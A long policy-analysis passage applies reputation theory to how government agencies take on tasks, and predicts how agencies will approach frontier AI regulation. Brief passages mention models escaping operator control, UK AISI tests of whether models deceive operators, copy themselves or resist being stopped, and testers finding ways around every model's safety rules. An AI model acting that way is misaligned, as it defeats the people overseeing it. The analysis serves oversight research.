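Carpenter and Krause object to using signalling models to explain agency reputation. In these models, an organization has a fixed hidden type, such as competent or incompetent, and its actions help an audience infer that type. Carpenter and Krause argue that government agencies have many audiences and no single underlying type for them to discover.

Unlike traditional signalling models, Holmstrom's basic model does not assume that the manager has private knowledge of his own talent, and the main form of the agency model makes no such assumption about the agency. But both models still assume that there is only one quality to learn about, and the agency model has only one audience learning about it.

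Having several audiences is the easier difficulty to handle. Each audience can have its own starting belief and its own view of what competence could have prevented. After the same disaster, legislators might lower their belief to 0.333, while engineers, who think hardly anything would have helped, lower theirs only to 0.487. The agency's loss then depends on which audience controls its powers. *Horizontal reputation and strategic audience management* (Bouvard and Levy, 2017) models a decision maker who uses one reputation to influence several audiences with different biases. The best reputation in this model is an intermediate one that suits the average audience, and decision makers who overreact in pursuing it can leave people worse off than if reputation had played no role.

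The model's assumption that each agency has a single type is harder to fix. An agency may be good at testing products and poor at handling emergencies, and after a disaster its critics and defenders will argue about which of these failed. Its abilities can also change, as FEMA's did under Witt, which makes its earlier record a poor guide to what it can do now. People can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about an agency once they agree on which quality to judge, but not to decide which quality that should be.

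These problems make figures like 1.5 points and a blame share of 0.75 useless as estimates for a real agency. The result about expected beliefs holds up better because it applies separately to each audience that follows Bayes' rule, whichever quality that audience is judging. So anyone who says an agency avoided a task because disasters are rare and conspicuous still has to explain what the agency stood to lose, who could have taken it away, and whom people would have blamed if the agency had stayed out.

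## How well the evidence supports the theory

Histories of the Post Office, the FDA and FEMA can show how reputation may have influenced particular decisions, but a few chosen cases can't show how often it does. Researchers have therefore also studied larger sets of decisions, mostly to see how regulators respond to public criticism.

### When a regulator answers its critics

Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, studied how Israel's banking regulator reacted to publicly expressed opinions about it between 1998 and mid-2009. They coded the material by content and compared areas of the regulator's work. The regulator tended to stay silent on issues outside its jurisdiction and on subjects where it generally had a strong reputation. It tended to respond on core parts of its job where its reputation was weaker or still forming.

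The regulator was readier to speak about its weak spots than its strengths. This can be reconciled with the idea that agencies avoid their weak spots, because these were in work the regulator already had to do. People would probably blame it for failures there whether or not it spoke, so in the worked model's terms its blame share was high and silence offered little protection. Outside its jurisdiction, its blame share was probably lower, and a reply might have led people to associate it with a problem they did not yet blame it for. *Taking Stock*, Maor's later review of this research, suggests that agencies may use silence to avoid such associations.

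The results fit the narrower claim that an agency avoids areas where it is weak until it no longer can, and then defends itself. Even this claim goes beyond the data, because replying to a critic is a much smaller commitment than taking on a new task.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Officials may have had nothing to add, or politicians may have told them to keep quiet, a possibility Maor acknowledges. He points out that to keep a whole agency silent, its leaders have to control who speaks to outsiders, write rules about what staff may not discuss, and punish anyone who breaks them, unless staff are loyal enough to stay silent without such rules. Rules of this kind would be much better evidence of deliberate silence than an unanswered newspaper article.

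Moschella and Pinto (2019), in *Central banks' communication as reputation management*, found a similar pattern at the US Federal Reserve. When concern grew that the bank might have to reverse its policies, it was more likely to talk about credit easing (efforts to make borrowing easier) and financial stability, where its reputation was weak or not yet established. It gave less prominence to inflation and economic activity, where its reputation was secure. Similar results from another country make it less likely that the Israeli pattern was a coincidence. However, unfamiliar policies also need more explaining, so officials who only wanted the public to understand them might have talked about the same subjects.

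### Accusations of doing too little or too much

In *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*, Gilad, Maor and Bloom (2015) studied the Israeli regulator again, using data from 1996 to 2012. They used multinomial logistic regression to estimate how circumstances affected the chances of each of the regulator's possible responses to criticism. The regulator tended to deny claims that regulation was excessive. When critics called regulation too lenient, it was more inclined to admit a problem, but it mostly blamed someone else.

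This difference is informative because a regulator that thought its rules were about right would have denied both charges. The regulator might have admitted to problems with leniency because a flat denial would look terrible if a bank later failed. But it may also have been telling the truth, if there were real gaps in regulation and other bodies were responsible for them.

Of the responses in these studies, shifting blame comes closest to a statement about jurisdiction, because a regulator that admits a problem and blames another body is telling the public that somebody else should have dealt with it. But the regulator made these statements about problems that people had already raised, so they do not show whether it would have turned down responsibility in advance.

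Jan Boon and colleagues suspect that the way the media work may drive what agencies say. In *Taking Stock*, Maor replies that agencies' responses vary with the strength of their reputation and the content of the allegation, which suggests that officials plan their responses. This is only partly convincing, because journalists may press hardest for an answer when an agency looks weak, and that would produce some of the same variation.

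### The pace of enforcement at the FDA

Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, tested whether public criticism changes what an agency does as well as what it says. They measured how long two enforcement divisions in the FDA's drug centre took to decide on warning letters, which tell companies they appear to be breaking the rules. More critical media coverage of the FDA's role in protecting consumers led to quicker decisions, and more positive coverage led to slower ones. The effect appeared only when press coverage was relatively intense.

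This is better evidence than a count of public statements, because a warning letter has consequences for a company and the time taken to decide on it is easy to measure. The results could have contradicted the theory, since the divisions might have ignored the press or become more hesitant under attack. But concern for reputation may not explain the results. Serious violations may attract heavy, critical coverage and also give officials a good reason to hurry, whatever they think about their reputation. Members of Congress who saw the coverage may also have pressed the FDA to act.

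Nearly all the critics accused the divisions of enforcing too little, so issuing letters sooner was an obvious response. We can't tell from this what the FDA would have done if its critics had been evenly split between wanting more enforcement and wanting less. But the result suggests that criticism can make an agency work harder at a task it already has, much as the Israeli regulator spoke up about its weaker areas.

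### Do people remember a regulator's mistakes?

In the worked model, an agency avoids a dangerous task partly because its reputation recovers so slowly from a disaster. Carpenter similarly assumes that a regulator cannot regain the reputation it loses by approving a truly dangerous drug. Maor (2011) questions that assumption in *Organizational Reputations and the Observability of Public Warnings in 10 Pharmaceutical Markets*.

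Maor compared ten countries, including the United States, Germany, South Africa and Israel, between 1975 and 2004. He expected the media to pay least attention to a regulator's mistakes when it was known mainly for scientific skill in evaluating drugs before approval, or when it copied the decisions of such agencies. He expected the most coverage where the media saw the regulator as a guarantor of public safety. The data supported both predictions, and he concluded that the results undermine Carpenter's assumption.

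His conclusion assumes that media coverage is a guide to lasting damage. Light coverage might mean that a regulator lost little reputation, which would not show that it could recover from a large loss. The study offers more convincing evidence that the same kind of error can bring more public attention to one agency than to another. An agency that has promised to keep people safe may therefore have more to fear from a new danger than one that has only promised good science.

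### Two verdicts on the same chemical

*Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) examines whether reputational threats affect scientific work itself by comparing how two agencies assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. The French food safety agency, ANSES, warned in September 2011 that the chemical might affect health even at low doses. EFSA, the EU's food safety adviser, concluded in January 2015 that it posed no health risk to any age group at current exposure levels. According to Rimkutė, the agencies had similar scientific resources and faced the same uncertainties.

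ANSES and EFSA faced very different political pressures. In France, sixteen campaign groups petitioned for a total ban, consumers were worried, and the health ministry asked ANSES for several reports. Soon after ANSES issued its warning, the National Assembly voted to ban the chemical in all materials that touch food, and only two of the 350 participating members opposed the ban. EFSA faced conflicting demands from industry, campaigners and national governments, and nobody was strong enough to impose a single answer.

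Rimkutė argues that ANSES therefore presented itself as a guardian of public health, while EFSA emphasized its scientific rigour. Their methods differed accordingly. ANSES assessed whether the chemical could cause harm, but not how likely that harm was. EFSA weighed different kinds of evidence, estimated people's exposure, and extended its deadlines several times in a review that took almost three years.

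The comparison is plausible, but it is a qualitative study of only two agencies. Rimkutė used documents, a public meeting and 13 interviews, only three of them with agency staff. She acknowledges that she did not test other explanations, such as how well each agency was protected from politicians. This matters because French politicians wanted a strict answer and a ministry had commissioned the work. ANSES might have leaned towards caution to please its superiors, rather than to protect its wider reputation.

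### Measuring what audiences believe

To test the theory properly, researchers need to know how good an agency's reputation is, but Maor wrote in 2016 that scholars in this field measured threats to reputation that appeared in the media, and that none measured reputation itself. A hostile article may change few people's beliefs, especially if they already distrust the newspaper. Corporate reputation is easier to measure because scholars can use share prices and long-running consumer rankings, which government agencies don't have.

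Surveys can measure beliefs directly. Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, developed a questionnaire about the European Chemicals Agency and tested it on two groups of 361 and 347 respondents. The researchers had the agency identify people with a stake in its work, reasoning that these people knew it better than the general public did and that its success depended on their views.

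This choice of respondents gives a clear picture of one highly educated audience, since about 70% of each group had a master's, professional or doctoral degree. The agency may also have left out some of its harshest critics. After a disaster, its future could depend on legislators and voters who had never thought about it before, and a survey of this kind would provide little information about them.

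Son (2025), in *Measuring the multidimensional reputation of a medicines regulatory agency*, surveyed 1,000 members of the South Korean public, chosen to match the population by age, sex and region, about the country's medicines regulator. He used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found three dimensions of reputation, whereas Carpenter's theory has four. Ordinary people may not separate all the qualities that scholars do, although the result could also reflect the wording of the questions or something particular to South Korea. If the public does have a simpler view, an agency that sacrifices one dimension to protect another may gain less than its officials expect.

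Another weakness of surveys is that few go back far enough to show what people thought before a past decision. Researchers can study older periods through what agencies wrote. In *Building organizational reputation in the European regulatory state* (2020), Rimkutė counted words associated with each of the four dimensions in the communications of EU agencies. Regulatory agencies stressed their technical, procedural and moral qualities more than other agencies did. Word counts are easy to repeat on large amounts of text, but they can miss subtler messages that an agency sends to particular audiences. In *Machine Learning for Public Administration Research, with Application to Organizational Reputation* (2018), Anastasopoulos and Whitford showed how to train a computer model to study agencies' efforts to shape their reputations on social media.

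These methods measure the image an agency tries to project, which may be very different from what people believe about it. The Israeli study shows how this could mislead a researcher who treats frequent talk as a sign of strength. If an agency talks most about the areas where its reputation is weak, the researcher will mistake those areas for strong ones.

### Few tests of the choice to take on a task

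The quantitative studies cover agencies already responsible for a task, and measure whether officials answer a critic, what they say, or how quickly they act. Taking on a new responsibility is a different decision because it is much harder to reverse, and officials can sometimes avoid blame by not taking it on.

Maor's review shows how little research there is on how agencies decide which tasks to claim or avoid. Apart from studies of communication, it lists eleven kinds of agency behaviour that researchers have linked to reputation, including the speed of drug approvals, cooperation with other agencies and the use of public advice. Only one is about how agencies define their own jurisdictions, and for that the review cites Maor's study of four FDA claims. Two others are related, but they concern how agencies divide resources and attention between tasks they already have.

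There is also little statistical evidence that a good reputation leads to autonomy. *Measuring Reputational Signals Regarding Public Sector Professions* examines whether the signals people receive about teachers affect support for letting teachers make their own decisions. Signals from elected officials had no statistically significant association with that support, though some other signals did. This is weak evidence against Carpenter because teachers are a profession and not an agency, but it is a reason not to assume that praise from every audience brings more autonomy.

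The evidence is strongest for the claim that regulators notice threats to their reputation and adjust their behaviour, and much weaker for the claim that such threats determine which new problems they take on. The second claim rests mainly on case histories, such as FEMA's refusal of terrorism training. These are still useful, because a detailed history can reveal an offer or a refusal that no data set includes.

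### Can the theory explain any outcome?

Reputation could perhaps be used to explain anything an agency does. If officials answer a critic, a researcher can say they are defending a weak spot, and if they stay silent, that they are confident or keeping their distance. The FDA supposedly protected its reputation by claiming authority over human cloning, and FEMA by leaving terrorism to others. Rimkutė's review of the field, though sympathetic to the theory, says that agencies have "great leeway" in how they manage their reputations. They can stress any of four dimensions of reputation to many audiences, so a researcher explaining a decision afterwards can nearly always find a combination that fits.

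Some refinements make the theory even harder to test. According to Maor, Madalina Busuioc and Martin Lodge distinguish between an agency's core reputational concerns and its less important ones. The distinction is sensible, but whenever an agency ignored criticism, a researcher could claim that the criticism didn't affect a core concern. Maor argues that Carpenter pays too much attention to outside threats and too little to how officials interpret them. He is probably right, but officials' interpretations are mostly private, so an agency's response would be harder to predict from public information.

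It is fair to be suspicious when someone uses reputation to explain a single decision after the event. The statistical studies deserve less suspicion because they looked for patterns that might not have been there. Maor's ten-country study also shows that scholars in the field are willing to test and reject one another's assumptions. Even the bisphenol A study bases its predictions on something observable: how united the demands on an agency are, which a researcher can judge without knowing what the agency decided. But Rimkutė knew both agencies' conclusions when she judged the pressures on them, which weakens the study.

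In a stricter test, researchers would answer the worked model's questions before an agency acts. They would judge what it stands to lose and whom people would blame, then accept the result even if it contradicted the theory. For example, it would be strong evidence against the theory if agencies regularly claimed dangerous tasks when they had valuable powers to lose, little to gain, and almost no chance of being blamed for avoiding the tasks. Without such independent measures, researchers can attribute to reputation whatever other explanations don't account for.

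### Do politicians simply assign the tasks?

The main rival to reputation theory is the principal-agent approach. On this view, presidents and legislators (the principals) delegate work to agencies and use budgets, appointments and oversight to get what they want. They give an agency a new task because they expect this to serve their aims, and the agency's own wishes matter much less.

This account is plausible because legislatures write the laws that define most jurisdictions, and presidents can often tell agency heads what to do. It also fits Samuel Kernell's argument that Congress expanded rural mail delivery to win votes, and David Lewis's finding that political turnover is a cause of agency terminations.

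The approach explains less well cases like Gifford Pinchot's, in which an official helped change what Congress wanted. It also explains less about problems that politicians have not noticed, because they can't assign a task they don't know about, and an agency that speaks early may influence their choice when they take an interest.

The two accounts often predict the same thing. A good record can simply reassure politicians who already want the work done, as with the rural mail trials, so evidence that respected agencies receive more tasks would not establish autonomy in Carpenter's sense.

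The timing of a change in responsibility can help show whether reputation or politicians' preferences caused it. If responsibility moves after an election, while opinions of the agencies involved have stayed the same, politicians' preferences are the better explanation. Reputation probably played a part if the move follows an agency's conspicuous success or failure and the same politicians are still in office.

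Researchers could also compare the accounts statistically, because they have several measures of agencies' political leanings. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes some of them. One classifies US agencies by the president's party when they were created, and another uses their employees' campaign donations. More than 1,500 federal executives completed a 2014 survey that asked whether certain agencies' policy views were liberal, conservative or neither. The paper argues for using language models when events disrupt surveys of experts. It deals with ideology, but researchers might try the same approach for reputation if they checked the results against real audiences.

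With both kinds of measure, a researcher could list the agencies that might plausibly have received each new task Congress has created. The researcher could then check whether Congress tended to choose the agency closest to its politics or the one with the best reputation for that kind of work. If political closeness predicted the choices and reputation did not improve the prediction, Carpenter's account would look much less useful outside the cases he studied. The comparison would still leave out problems that Congress never assigned to anyone, where an agency's own decision to volunteer may matter most.

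## What the theory predicts for frontier AI

An agency that claimed responsibility for preventing a catastrophe from frontier AI would have to convince its audiences that it could do the job, and at present no agency can convince them. Government work on AI may still be useful, since an agency can lower a risk without being able to prove it. But Carpenter's theory depends on what audiences believe, and they have very little evidence by which to judge an agency's ability to prevent a catastrophe.

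### Why no agency can show that it would prevent a catastrophe

Successful prevention would be hard to see. If an agency blocked an AI model that would have escaped its operators' control, there might be no comparison like the one thalidomide provided, and the developer could say the model had been safe. Years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence of the agency's competence. With the odds in the worked model, a competent agency has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, compared with 82% for an incompetent one.

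No agency has a track record with frontier AI. A drug regulator can point to thousands of past decisions and show how the drugs turned out, but frontier models are only a few years old, and nobody has experience preventing the worst things they might do.

The agency could try to prove its ability by testing models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Scores on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. The report cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, experts and governments increasingly agree about this, even where they regulate AI very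 differently.

Britain's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is open about these limits. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, first published before it took that name in February 2025, says the science is "too nascent" for tests to certify that a system is safe. One difficulty is that testers may not discover everything a model can do, because users can draw out new abilities by rewording requests, training the model further or connecting it to other software. Testers also can't safely test the most dangerous actions, so they use substitute tasks and must show that these are realistic.

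AI companies hold the models and much of the expertise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. The institute has since tested models before their release. But an agency that depends on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, which may make other audiences doubt its independence.

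### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison between AI and medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The paper concerns approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence about it. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on their analysis in a detailed proposal for approving frontier models. Its long list of unsolved problems is more persuasive because *Certified Safe* favours approval regulation.

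| What approval regulation needs | How drug or aircraft regulators meet it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over entry to the market | A company cannot market a new drug without the FDA's approval | A US order of 2026 asks participating developers for early access |
| Companies that will need approval again | Drug companies depend on a stream of new products | Probably met, because new models soon overtake old ones |
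| A full list of requirements | Rules for large aircraft contain thousands of detailed conditions | Nobody can list all the ways a model might cause a catastrophe |
| Tests that show whether a product meets them | Clinical trials and test flights | Tests do not reliably predict behaviour in use |
| Enough data to estimate the risks | More than a century of experience with drugs | Little experience, and none with catastrophe |
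| A product that stays as tested | A drug is a fixed object | Developers can alter a model or run a different version |

Carpenter and Ezell think the second condition gives a regulator a lot of influence over drug companies. A company that wants approval for its next drug has good reason to behave well with its current one. *Certified Safe* expects AI developers to have a similar motive, though it warns that an unusually valuable model might tempt a company to cheat.

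The list of requirements is the hardest condition to meet. Aircraft rules, for example, require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Someone had to imagine that situation before writing the rule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators may wrongly assume future harms will resemble past ones. *Certified Safe* adds that a model might meet every requirement on a list and still fail because several small faults combine.

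Quantifying risk is a related problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration caps the expected casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* quotes Carpenter and Ezell on the "inapposite mapping between the world of AI and the world of large samples" in which approval regulation works. The paper expresses more doubt than they seem to have about whether this mismatch matters, because a regulator might manage without precise figures if it required developers to reduce risks as far as is practicable.

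Even good tests fail if a company misreports the results or tests one product and uses another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI developer might similarly get approval for one model and release another, or secretly use an unapproved model internally. *Certified Safe* rates this among the most serious obstacles to approval.

Established agencies face this difficulty too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the FDA's review works reasonably well for the more than 1,250 AI devices it has authorized, most of which use fixed algorithms that reviewers can examine. As of that paper, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. In a discussion paper described in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026),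 the FDA says such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual testing to be practical. So even a gatekeeper as well known as the FDA doubts that its methods will work for a single use of AI in a field it already regulates.

### Could authority come before competence?

An agency may not have to prove its competence before it regulates frontier AI, because the FDA did not start with the methods it has today. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Companies had to produce evidence to reach the market, and a field of expertise grew up around that requirement.

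The FDA gained the power to demand evidence of drug safety after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a common antibacterial drug in a liquid containing a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining stock, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe.

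This history is an objection to the idea that competence must come first. A legislature could require AI developers to produce evidence now and let an agency learn by judging it. But the FDA learned while drugs were harming limited numbers of people. If a danger could cause mass deaths the first time it occurs, an agency's early mistakes could do far more harm.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules fit particular applications of AI better than general-purpose models. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays works, because there is an agreed result to check it against. The makers of a general-purpose model may not promise anything that specific. For those models, the institute suggests drawing on financial regulation, where officials watch for failures that could spread through a whole system.

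### Skill at testing and performance at prevention

An agency can already build a technical reputation for work on frontier AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicized how long UK AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers found some way around the protections of every system they examined. These results are evidence that the institute can find weaknesses, but not that it can remove them.

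UK AISI's performative reputation depends on what people think its job is. If the job is to test models, it performs well when it finishes a sound test on time. If the job is to prevent a catastrophe, it has almost nothing to show. Officials therefore have an incentive to define the job as testing and to correct anyone who expects more.

Agencies can also earn a procedural reputation, but secrecy makes this harder. The American order of 2026 sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence, both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu wants outside research centres to check the assessments. Secrecy may be needed to keep dangerous knowledge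 from attackers, but it also prevents most people from judging whether the agency was fair or right.

A lack of common methods has a similar effect. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but objected that its tests differed from those of its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI (now CAISSI). If two respected testers can reach different conclusions about the same model, audiences have less reason to rely on either.

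An agency's moral reputation will depend on whom people think it is protecting. Someone worried about catastrophe may admire an agency that delays a model, while a patient hoping for a new treatment may resent it. Voluntary cooperation with developers could help a testing body get access to their models but also make the public suspect it is too friendly with them.

### What the predictions assume

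The six predictions below are inferences from the theory and the worked model, and do not appear in this form in any of the sources. They concern what agencies do when they have some choice, because a task that a president or legislature imposes on an agency is weak evidence of the agency's own preferences. An agency claims a task when it publicly states that it has responsibility and authority for the task, or publicly asks for them.

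Some of the evidence is older than the predictions. UK AISI's founding paper, for instance, came out in 2023, so it can illustrate the reasoning behind a prediction but can't test the prediction.

### Prediction 1: agencies claim familiar dangers and leave loss of control alone

Agencies that already work on cyberattacks or biological weapons will claim those parts of the AI problem, and none will volunteer to prevent loss of control over AI. A cybersecurity agency has relevant staff, and the public would probably blame it for an AI-assisted attack anyway. It may also have information that no company has. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests on national security issues, because the work requires very sensitive information. This argument is close to Carpenter's idea of uniqueness. The AI Security Institute likewise says it focuses partly on areas where government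 has specific expertise.

No existing agency is a natural fit for handling loss of control over AI, because none is known for keeping machines under human control when they resist. An agency that took on the job could not point to similar work it had done well.

Testing AI models for abilities that could lead to loss of control does not make an agency responsible for preventing it, so UK AISI is not a clear counterexample to the theory. Its founding paper lists loss of control among the subjects it would test, and it planned to check whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them.

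The prediction would be wrong if an established agency claimed authority to prevent loss of control without being told to. It would also be doubtful if cyber and biological agencies disowned the AI dangers in their own fields. Even if the prediction proves right, reputation may not be the reason. Existing laws cover cyberattacks and weapons far more clearly than loss of control, and some officials may think loss of control is unlikely. Interviews, or records of what officials believed about the danger, would help tell these explanations apart.

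### Prediction 2: measurement and advice come before responsibility

Agencies will offer to test models and advise on them well before they ask to be responsible for preventing catastrophes. They can complete a test, publish the result and get credit for it within weeks. Someone else then decides whether to release the model, and takes most of the blame if the decision is wrong.

UK AISI's founding paper closely fits this prediction. It says the institute is not a regulator, will not label any system safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* later described the institute's published results as a shared evidence base, published partly to build trust.

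Such caution is justified regardless of reputation, because the tests cannot certify safety. Ministers also decided the institute's role, so its limits may reflect their views about regulation. If testing improves, it will be easier to tell whether an agency is cautious because of the tests' limits or because it wants to protect its reputation. An agency that still refused to judge safety after its experts thought they could would look more self-protective.

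Evidence against the prediction would include an agency seeking power to block releases before it had done any notable testing, or several agencies competing for a duty to prevent catastrophe while showing little interest in measurement.

Testing still carries some reputational risk for an agency. The UK government said in 2023 that it expected progress in testing to provide an early warning of some of the most concerning risks. If a disaster came without a warning, people would ask why. This prediction is the most likely of the six to hold, but an advisory role may protect an agency less than officials expect.

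### Prediction 3: claims cluster after incidents and rivals' moves

If Maor's account of the FDA also holds for other agencies, they will make more claims over frontier AI soon after serious incidents, or soon after another agency starts writing rules, than at other times.

In the worked model, though, news that a danger is greater than people thought can also discourage an agency from claiming a task. Agencies are therefore most likely to claim tasks after incidents that make their own silence look bad, which need not be the incidents that reveal the greatest danger. Health and cybersecurity agencies should make more claims after an AI-assisted attack on a hospital than after a laboratory finding that a model deceives its testers.

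In a busy field, many claims will follow an incident by chance, which can seem to confirm the prediction. Suppose there are six serious incidents a year, evenly spaced, and a researcher counts every claim made within 30 days after one. Those periods cover 180 days, so they would include about half of all claims even if the incidents had no effect. A fair test needs a list of incidents and rivals' moves compiled without looking at the claims, including events that no claim followed. The prediction would fail if claims were no more common in the weeks after these events than in the rest of the year, or if they mostly followed the timetable of budgets and new laws.

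### Prediction 4: agencies with strong reputations hold back more than new ones

A well-regarded agency that takes on frontier AI and fails risks losing powers it won through other work. A new agency has fewer powers to lose and needs to show why it exists.

In the worked model, this pattern reverses when most people would blame the strong agency anyway. A researcher therefore has to measure how many people would blame the agency before looking at what it did. Otherwise, caution and boldness would both seem to confirm the theory.

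This is the least certain of the predictions. A new agency has less reputation to lose but may lose all of it, since a body created for frontier AI has no other work to fall back on. UK AISI was new in 2023 and still took on no responsibility for releases. Comparing new AI bodies with old agencies is also an unfair test, because governments created the new bodies to work on AI, so they would do that whatever their reputations.

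A better comparison would use established agencies with similar legal powers over the same danger, and surveys of their reputations taken beforehand. The prediction would be wrong if the most admired agencies were usually the first to seek responsibility for catastrophic risk, even though few people would have blamed them for staying out. The FDA's slow approach to generative AI devices is only weak evidence for the prediction, because the FDA is already responsible for medical devices and routinely asks for public comment.

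### Prediction 5: a reluctant agency stresses procedure over results

Suppose a legislature makes an unwilling agency responsible for frontier AI. The agency can't show that it is preventing a catastrophe, but it can show that it met its deadlines, consulted widely and completed every step the law requires. If something goes wrong, its officials can say they followed the rules. Its public statements are therefore likely to focus on process and contain few commitments that anyone could check against outcomes.

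A willing agency may also use procedural language, because nobody has good measures of success at preventing AI catastrophes and the law requires agencies to follow procedures however they feel about the task. Procedural language alone would therefore be weak evidence of reluctance. Researchers would need to compare reluctant and willing agencies with similar duties, perhaps using word counts like those Rimkutė applied to EU agencies, and check that the reluctant ones had objected before they received the task.

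If an unwilling agency set itself a numerical limit on risk, as aviation regulators do for space launches, and accepted public responsibility for meeting it, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

An agency's audience also matters. An intelligence agency answers largely to people with security clearances, so it may have little need to look fair to outsiders. Liu's complaint about the NSA's dual role suggests that an agency can take on AI testing without much visible procedure, but we can't tell from it whether the NSA wanted the job.

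### Prediction 6: avoidance ends once inaction draws the blame

An agency that has kept away from frontier AI will claim it when its audiences start to blame the agency for doing nothing. The FDA's claim over human cloning followed this course. This prediction concerns change within a single agency, whereas Prediction 3 concerns when claims happen across government.

If reputation explains why an agency takes on frontier AI after avoiding it, blame for staying out should rise first. Researchers could measure that blame by counting hearings and editorials that name the agency, or by regularly surveying people about whom they would hold responsible for an AI disaster. If an agency still stayed out after a sustained rise in blame, while its powers and budget were at risk, that would be serious evidence against the theory. If it reversed course without any rise in blame, the cause was probably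 something else, such as new leadership or money.

The agency may not get the chance to reverse, because legislators who have lost patience can create a new body or give the task to a competitor. The agency may also claim the task but do very little, which would satisfy the wording of the prediction without improving anyone's safety. Researchers should therefore look for new staff, rules or inspections as well as a statement.

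A reversal driven by blame would be most useful after a small incident, because after a catastrophe it would come too late for the people it was meant to protect.

### How an agency could build a reputation

Carpenter's history suggests another route, in which officials take on narrow tasks with visible results, as postal officials did with their trials of rural delivery. Applying this to frontier AI is an inference, since the history is about much older agencies.

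One suitable task would be to detect large training runs, in which companies use huge amounts of computing power to create new models. *Certified Safe* describes this as comparatively easy, partly because few data centres could handle such runs in 2024, when the paper was published. An agency could compare what companies reported with what inspectors found, and outsiders could see whether it had missed any runs.

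The agency could also make its tests checkable by recording, before a model's release, which weaknesses it expects users to find, then publishing how many of its forecasts proved right. A few years of accurate forecasts would be much better evidence of skill than the absence of a catastrophe. The agency would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but it could let independent experts with security clearances confirm the scores.

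Requiring developers to document their models would also help. The AI Now Institute argues that this would be a big improvement even if regulators had no power to approve models. An agency that collected the records, found errors in them and published useful parts would win over researchers and other regulators, and so gain some of the broad support that Carpenter thinks an agency needs.

These tasks could lead to larger ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of major training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, including a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually some runs might need approval in advance. The proposal ties these steps to rising risk, but they would also let an agency build a reputation. If officials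 handled notifications without leaking trade secrets, companies would have some reason to trust them with risk assessments. If officials then judged those assessments carefully, legislators would have some reason to consider giving the agency approval powers.

The largest difficulty is how long a reputation takes to build. Wiley's campaign took about twenty years, while *Certified Safe* notes that frontier models outgrow most standard tests within a few years. An agency could therefore build an excellent reputation for testing a kind of model that is no longer in use.

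Success at small tasks can also mislead. Politicians might assume that an agency that accurately forecasts ordinary failures could also contain a model trying to evade control, even though it has not shown this. The Financial Services Authority's good reputation before 2008 shows how far an agency's reputation can exceed its ability to handle rare dangers. Officials taking the gradual route would need to keep telling their admirers what they have not yet proved they can do, although this might slow the growth of their reputation.

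## What agencies did about frontier AI in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, was the American body best placed to build a reputation through small, checkable tasks. At the start of 2026 it had expert staff and working relationships with leading developers, and it was free to publish its results. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

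### How CAISI lost its public role

In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

In May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while the administration finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

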